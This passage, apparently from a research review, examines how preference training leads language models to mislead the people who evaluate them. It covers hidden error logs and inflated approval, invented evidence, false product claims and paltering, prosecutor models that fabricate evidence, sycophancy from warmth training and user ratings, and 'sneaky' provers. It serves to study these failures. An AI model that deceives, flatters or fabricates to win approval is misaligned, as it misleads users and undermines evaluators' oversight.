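They also expected that pairs with a vocabulary close to that of the general benchmarks would interfere more, because similar text should use the same parameters. In the first four groups, however, forgetting didn't increase with similarity. It was 0.95 points for the least similar pairs and 0.84 for the fourth group, with no steady trend in between. Less similar pairs did produce larger gains in preference accuracy, so vocabulary similarity is still useful for choosing data.

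Their selection method, BALIGN, combines the three properties into one risk score and drops the riskiest pairs. Kim and colleagues report that it preserves general skills without giving up gains in alignment. These losses are small compared with the 10 to 20 points in some other experiments, so it is unclear how much selection would help in a severe case. Their measure of alignment also can't detect likelihood displacement, because it counts how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The model in the three-answer example would pass that test after losing half its accuracy.

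## Answers that convince evaluators without being right

An alignment tax can arise even when evaluators judge every answer correctly. When they sometimes accept wrong answers, a model can also earn approval by making its errors harder to notice. Preference training should encourage this, and so raise approval more than correctness, if evaluators miss some errors, the reward follows what they approve, and hiding an error is sometimes easier than fixing it.

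### What the argument needs

Let $A$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers that evaluators approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve, known as their false positive rate. Total approval is

$$P=A\,h+(1-A)\,f,$$

and a small change in it is approximately

$$\Delta P\approx(h-f)\,\Delta A+A\,\Delta h+(1-A)\,\Delta f.$$

Training can raise approval by making more answers right, making right answers easier to recognize, or making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. To raise overall approval to 70% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 75% of the time. Approval would also reach 70% if the model were still right half the time but evaluators approved 60% of its wrong answers.

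The first premise requires evaluators' mistakes to depend on something the model can change, such as its tone or what it leaves out. If evaluators approved a random 40% of wrong answers whatever the model wrote, $f$ would be constant and training could not raise it.

The second premise holds only if the reward model misses the same flaws that human evaluators miss. Otherwise, training may exploit flaws that the reward model misses but people would notice at once, and human approval would fall along with accuracy.

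Whether hiding errors is easier than fixing them depends on the problem. Training compares the model's sampled answers. If none of them is right, it can only reinforce more convincing wrong answers over less convincing ones. If right answers are common and evaluators recognize them, training should favour those. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar covariance condition for agreement with a user's stated belief.

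### Evaluators who see only part of the evidence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when evaluators see only some of what happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and $o(s)$ the part of it that the evaluator observes. From this the evaluator forms a belief $B(s'\mid o(s))$, the probability that the events were really $s'$. The evaluator's estimate of the value is then

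$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF trains a model to maximize the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the events look. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ for that average and $J$ for the average true value. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

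Replacing the truly best model with the one that looks best cannot lower $J_{\text{obs}}$ or raise $J$. If the model that looks best is not truly the best, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ must grow, so evaluators overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a model looks better because evaluators overestimate it more. Their example is an assistant that hides the error messages from a failed software installation. They call it "overjustification" when a model gives up real value to make its good work more visible, as when an assistant clutters the output with overly detailed logs.

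Training can favour an assistant that hides its results if evaluators overestimate how often it succeeds. In a hypothetical example, one assistant shows the full log of each installation and succeeds 60% of the time, while a second shows nothing and succeeds 50% of the time. Evaluators score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If they assume that an installation with no log has an 80% chance of having worked, the second assistant averages 0.8 and the first 0.6, so training favours the worse assistant. If they assumed a chance below 60%, training would favour the better one.

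Evaluators who knew exactly how the second assistant behaved would guess 50% and score it correctly. Lang and colleagues note that, more generally, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ when the evaluator is an ideal reasoner who knows the model's behaviour, though they consider this case unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic during training, when the behaviour keeps changing.

### A test with human evaluators

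Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the argument on people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.
- APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on human-written arguments and then trained it with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model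 for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 for true correctness, which supports the second premise.

The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

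| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | All evaluation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Correctness barely improved in any setting, and with the general reward model it fell from about 52% to about 50%. Roughly half the answers in that setting were wrong, so a 23.5-point rise in the false positive rate would add about 12 points of approval, more than the whole gain in approval. This estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate from questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

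Reduced effort does not explain why evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF. The statistical evidence was weakest for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

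On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and its arguments more consistent. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and evaluators spotted a missing condition by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it was hard to follow, so the evaluators relied on three tests of their own, which it passed.

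When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

### The dispute over missing context

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. But when they examined the experiment's code, they found that much of the evidence needed for a right answer never reached the models.

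The training code cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens. The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the short version still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the language model's response, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had almost no way to check it.

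The language model's behaviour fits this account. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and even the published starting checkpoint chose B in 88.5% of cases. An accuracy of 50 to 52% is also no better than guessing between two options. A model in this position can gain little reward by reading more carefully, so its remaining option is to argue better for a guess.

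The critics then gave the full story to both the language model and a general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. The same kind of training that had seemed to teach only persuasion now greatly improved correctness.

Other changes could have contributed to this result. Full stories did not fit in Llama 2's context window, so Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1. They also asked the model to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's prompt. To test the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the text. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the small decline in the original experiment.

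Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it had disappeared even with the shortened stories. But the original argument doesn't require accuracy to fall, since people might still become easier to mislead if the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so they can't say whether that happened, or whether evaluators caught more errors once the models had the full story. They also tested only one of the three settings.

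Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that judges in an earlier study of AI debate had also worked without the full story. They added that common training software truncates text. The critics answered that the paper had not mentioned these choices and that the judges in the earlier study had other aids, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

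The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. Real evaluators often lack time or evidence. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgment it was meant to imitate. A developer who wanted right answers would also have little reason to withhold the text needed to find them.

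The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code shortened roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and left the rest complete. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is difficult to read. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward's main weakness was that it ran only two easy tests, but the evaluators' own checks were fairly similar.

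A reward model without the story gives right and wrong choices nearly the same average score, so the covariance between score and correctness is near zero and training has little effect on accuracy. If the language model lacks the story too, it can't learn to get a better reward by reading more carefully. Giving both models the full text can make the covariance positive. Whether spillover is positive may therefore depend on how much of the story each model sees, but neither team gave the full story to only one of them.

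### Assistants that know the facts

A shopping experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to advise customers on three products. The assistant saw a table of product features with some entries unspecified. The customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, providing 10,000 training examples.

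True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If the product had the feature, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. As RLHF continued, satisfaction at the end of the conversation rose while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models qualified, when neither did. The assistant had the facts here, so missing information can't explain its false claims.

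To compare what these assistants knew with what they claimed, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, changed one fact at a time in 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product either had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information about it in the table. These are the percentages of cases in which the 8B assistant claimed that the feature was present:

| Information in the table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
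|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

They also asked the models about the same facts in multiple-choice form and used the probability of each option as a measure of belief. With $p$ for the belief that a statement is true and $y$ for whether the assistant claims it is, their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI}=1-|\mathrm{corr}(p,y)|.$$

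The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs (or reliably contradict them) and near 1 when claims are almost unrelated to beliefs. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. The increase doesn't establish intent, since a model that answered yes to every question by default would also score near 1.

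After RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, while paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. For example, a response might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. In a regression on customers' decisions, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterward. The counts of paltering are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because an AI judge labelled the responses and human raters barely agreed on these categories.

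### Persuasion as the reward

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) removed quality from the reward almost entirely. They used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

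With jurors who started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Prosecutors invented more when jurors were harder to persuade. After training against these jurors, the 4B prosecutor used false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials after training against neutral jurors.

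Honest persuasion could work too. Across 8,800 trials, logical arguments were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies. These are correlations from a simulated juror, though. The model that played the juror also identified the invented claims, so its errors could affect both measurements.

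Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor models whether their fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and all versions made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. In the shopping experiments, training had left the models' measured beliefs largely unchanged, but some of the prosecutor models' fabrication came from failing to recognize that the claims were fabricated. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining clearer guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for dishonest ones worked better.

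Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind encourages untruthful answers much more than rewarding it for ordinary helpfulness ratings does. So the experiment is better evidence about training for sales or negotiation than about general chat training.

### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues addressed this problem in the shopping experiment by delaying the rating. A customer who rates a conversation immediately has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the simulated customer makes a decision and learns its outcome, for example whether the television really has 8K resolution, before comparing the conversations.

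The simulator doesn't use the assistant's claims to produce the outcome, so a false claim can change what the customer buys but not what they find out. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant can't exploit the inaccuracies through what it says.

In a test of the method, 200 people shopped with an assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. They gave one rating before learning whether their purchase met the requirements and another afterward.

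| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful assistant.

Some of the effect carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the original 8B model averaged 0.44. Training on immediate feedback lowered the score to 0.43, while training on hindsight feedback raised it to 0.50. Immediate feedback also made the model somewhat worse on the benchmark's tests of privacy and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth), while hindsight feedback improved it on both.

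Shopping suits this method because the outcome is simple and the simulator can look it up in the product table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture decisions whose effects unfold over many stages. The method would also help little with a mathematical proof if the simulator could not tell whether the proof was valid.

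## Warmth and agreement with users' mistakes

Assistants can start giving wrong answers even when nothing in their training rewards persuasion. Many developers train assistants to sound warm and friendly, and this can also change what the assistants say. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and measured how often the models then got facts wrong.

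### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

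The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 disinformation prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The researchers reworded the MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, as questions about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

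*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's press release about the study, gives the example of two versions of a model asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original version replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the escape.

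Ibrahim and colleagues also asked the same questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the assistant, or stated a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| Message | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
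| With any emotion | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate regression, in which the gap on plain questions is 6.8 points. A false belief therefore adds about 4 points to that gap, and more than half of the extra errors do not come from agreeing with the user.

The study's abstract and press release give a higher figure of 10 to 30 percentage points more errors for warm models. None of the averages comes near 30, and all four task averages on plain questions are below 10. The range must therefore describe particular combinations of model, task and message, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't specify which. For a typical warm model in this study, 7 to 12 points is a better summary.

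### Lost knowledge or different answers

Most of the evidence suggests that the warm models retained their factual knowledge but gave different answers. They scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so it may have lost some ability. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

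The effect of sadness is more direct evidence, because adding a sentence about feeling sad widened the gap by 4.5 points without changing a model's medical knowledge. Instructions alone could also cause errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on messages with a false belief, although the effect was usually smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

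This evidence doesn't cover every error. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask the warm models the same questions again with an instruction to give only the fact, so it's unclear how many of the errors on plain questions this would have fixed. MMLU may also be a poor test for this kind of loss, because its multiple-choice format leaves little room for tone. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty similarly lowered accuracy on TriviaQA but not on MMLU.

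The warm models' shorter replies explain little of their loss in accuracy. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer replies tended to be slightly more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The comparison is less controlled for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

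### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study lacked an important control. A cold rewrite also changes the tone, so they trained models on the original replies as well. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models with 8 billion parameters. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

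| Benchmark | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original replies | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original replies | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

Averaged over the three models, TriviaQA scores fell by 7.0 points after training on the original replies and 6.7 after training on the warm ones. MedQA scores fell by 5.0 and 5.3 points, respectively. Imitating these conversations caused the drops, and warmth had almost no additional effect on average. This matches Yin and colleagues' finding that a model can lose much of its mathematical skill by imitating chat answers.

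The result doesn't overturn the original study, though, because the two experiments differ. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and at twice the learning rate, which could make imitation more harmful. They tested only small models, whereas the cold control covered models with 32 billion parameters or more. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests. Training the larger models on the original replies with the original settings would help settle the dispute.

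Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test provides little evidence for or against an effect of warmth. Before any training, all three models already chose the answer that agreed with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

Both studies trained models to imitate example replies and used no preference score, so they don't show what happens when a developer rewards warmth directly. Reinforcement learning compares a model's own answers, so a reward that also tracked correctness could favour answers that are both warm and right. But reinforcement learning could also make a model much warmer than any example reply.

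In a small experiment of this kind, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on emotional messages for 500 steps with GRPO. A judge model scored each reply mainly for empathy and, to a lesser extent, for general quality, including accuracy, which it assessed without reference answers. Empathy on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. GSM8K stayed at 87% and TruthfulQA at 77%, while TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. The pattern resembles that of the warm models, but it comes from a single run, and the drop on MASK amounts to about seven prompts.

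### Agreement in preference data

Ordinary preference data can also reward agreement, even when nobody is training for warmth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They used these features to predict which answer the raters had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

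Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by selecting each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

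Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-$n$ sampling made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on their work. The model was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so preference training wasn't the only source of sycophancy.

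Shapira and colleagues help explain why the direction varies. They took questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

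They trace this tilt to the raters. If $p$ is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, the Bradley-Terry reward is higher for agreement on average when the mean of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ over such pairs is positive. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The mean is about −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction on average, even though raters lean towards agreement in most pairs.

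As with the bonus for padding, optimization magnifies even a moderate tilt. If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 points above every correction and $\beta=0.1$, a model that agreed with a mistake 10% of the time would do so 69% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents any increase:

$$\rho=\max\!\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}]}\right).$$

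In this example $\rho$ is exactly 0.3. In practice the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty.

More recent data suggest that human raters' preference for agreement is weaker than many accounts imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how far preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right.

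But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, though the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

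The grading instructions given to AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write rubrics for them. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric and with a counterpart that favoured the opposite value.

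After 1,000 steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired models grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect, so a rubric for a pleasant trait doesn't necessarily reward agreement.

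### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

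OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while user ratings score it 2 points below. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the correction still scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they have 40%, flattery scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

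These ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a later test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

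OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It completed the rollout on 25 April and changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

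OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. Neither account includes measurements of factual accuracy. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can increase flattery and validation, but it doesn't show how many more factual errors resulted.

### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Some forms of warmth reduce accuracy much less than others. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several system prompts, including Ibrahim and colleagues' instruction to talk like the user's closest friend. Empathy is scored from 1 to 5, and the other scores are percentages.

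| System prompt | Empathy | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and concise | 3.67 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 91.5 |
| Closest friend | 4.34 | 62.0 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Extreme empathy | 4.73 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Warmth with rules about accuracy | 3.79 | 73.6 | 85.3 | 90.1 |

The extreme prompt produced more empathy than the friend prompt but lost only about 1 point on the two factual tests. TriviaQA required an exact match, so some of the friend prompt's errors may have been right answers in casual wording. The prompt with accuracy rules, which told the model never to agree with a false claim just to be supportive, preserved factual accuracy but lost most of the extra empathy.

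Results also depended on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the friend prompt raised GSM8K accuracy from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered MedQA accuracy from 55.0% to 42.6%. The friend prompt's detailed instructions may have helped a weaker model organize its work on GSM8K. The prompt with accuracy rules raised MedQA accuracy to 61.4%.

Research on personality suggests a similar distinction between warmth and agreeableness. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a training method that made every tested model warmer and safer, with modest losses on MMLU. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that the same model was more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. Even so, models were usually less sycophantic when playing a character than by default.

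Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples from subjects close to those in their tests. In one version every answer was warm, while in the other the answers were direct for mathematics, firm for users' mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This time, warm training did not change Llama's or DeepSeek-R1's scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but it lowered Qwen3's by 2 to 3 points. However, many of the examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks, which may have hidden some of the harm.

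Uniformly warm training still lowered honesty on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. With tones matched to the subject, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. Both versions used the same user prompts, so the choice of conversations is less likely to explain the difference. However, the matched version included firm replies to mistaken users, and this direct practice in disagreeing may explain much of its advantage.

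## Explanations that readers can check

A clear explanation should protect correctness by letting readers follow the steps and catch mistakes, but whether it does depends on what "clear" means. The explanation may read well, meaning that people find it pleasant and easy to follow. It may be legible, meaning that a reader or a weaker model can use it to tell whether the answer is right. Or it may be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer.

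Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $50 coat and then adds 10% tax, which makes the price $44.

| Explanation | Reads well | Legible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sale saves you much more than the tax costs, so you pay only $45!", from a model that had simply taken 10% off | yes | no | no |
| "50×0.8=40;40×1.1=44", from a model that had memorized the answer and added the sums afterward | no | yes | no |
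| Two pages of false starts in English and Chinese, exactly as the model worked, ending in $44 | no | no | yes |

A rater who doesn't check the steps of an explanation can reward only its persuasiveness, which is why the evaluators in the previous sections approved convincing errors. Legibility is the property most closely connected to checkable correctness because it lets someone without the answer key tell right answers from wrong ones.

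### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly for legibility. The prover, a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier, a much smaller model, scored how convincing each solution was. It had to judge without the reference answer that verifiers in RLVR use.

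Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if solution $y$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,y)$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. A prover $\pi$ is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold for every problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Completeness:}\quad & c(x,\pi(x))=v(x,\pi(x))=1,\\
\text{Soundness:}\quad & c(x,\pi'(x))=0\;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x))=0\ \text{ for every prover }\pi'\text{ of the same kind.}
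\end{aligned}$$

Completeness means that the prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no similar prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Neither condition is informative alone, because a verifier that accepted everything would satisfy completeness if the prover were always right, and one that rejected everything would be sound. Real models meet neither condition perfectly, and Kirchner and colleagues aimed for approximate versions.

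Training for soundness requires someone who tries to cheat, so the prover plays two roles. Its prompt tells it to be either "helpful", which means writing convincing correct solutions, or "sneaky", which means writing convincing wrong ones. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Train the verifier to rank right solutions above wrong ones, with the same Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models.
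2. Train the prover on other problems with PPO, assigning it each role half the time.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting weights and begin the next round.

Let $q$ be 1 if a solution fits the prover's role (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, the reward $r(v,q)$ should satisfy

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2.$$

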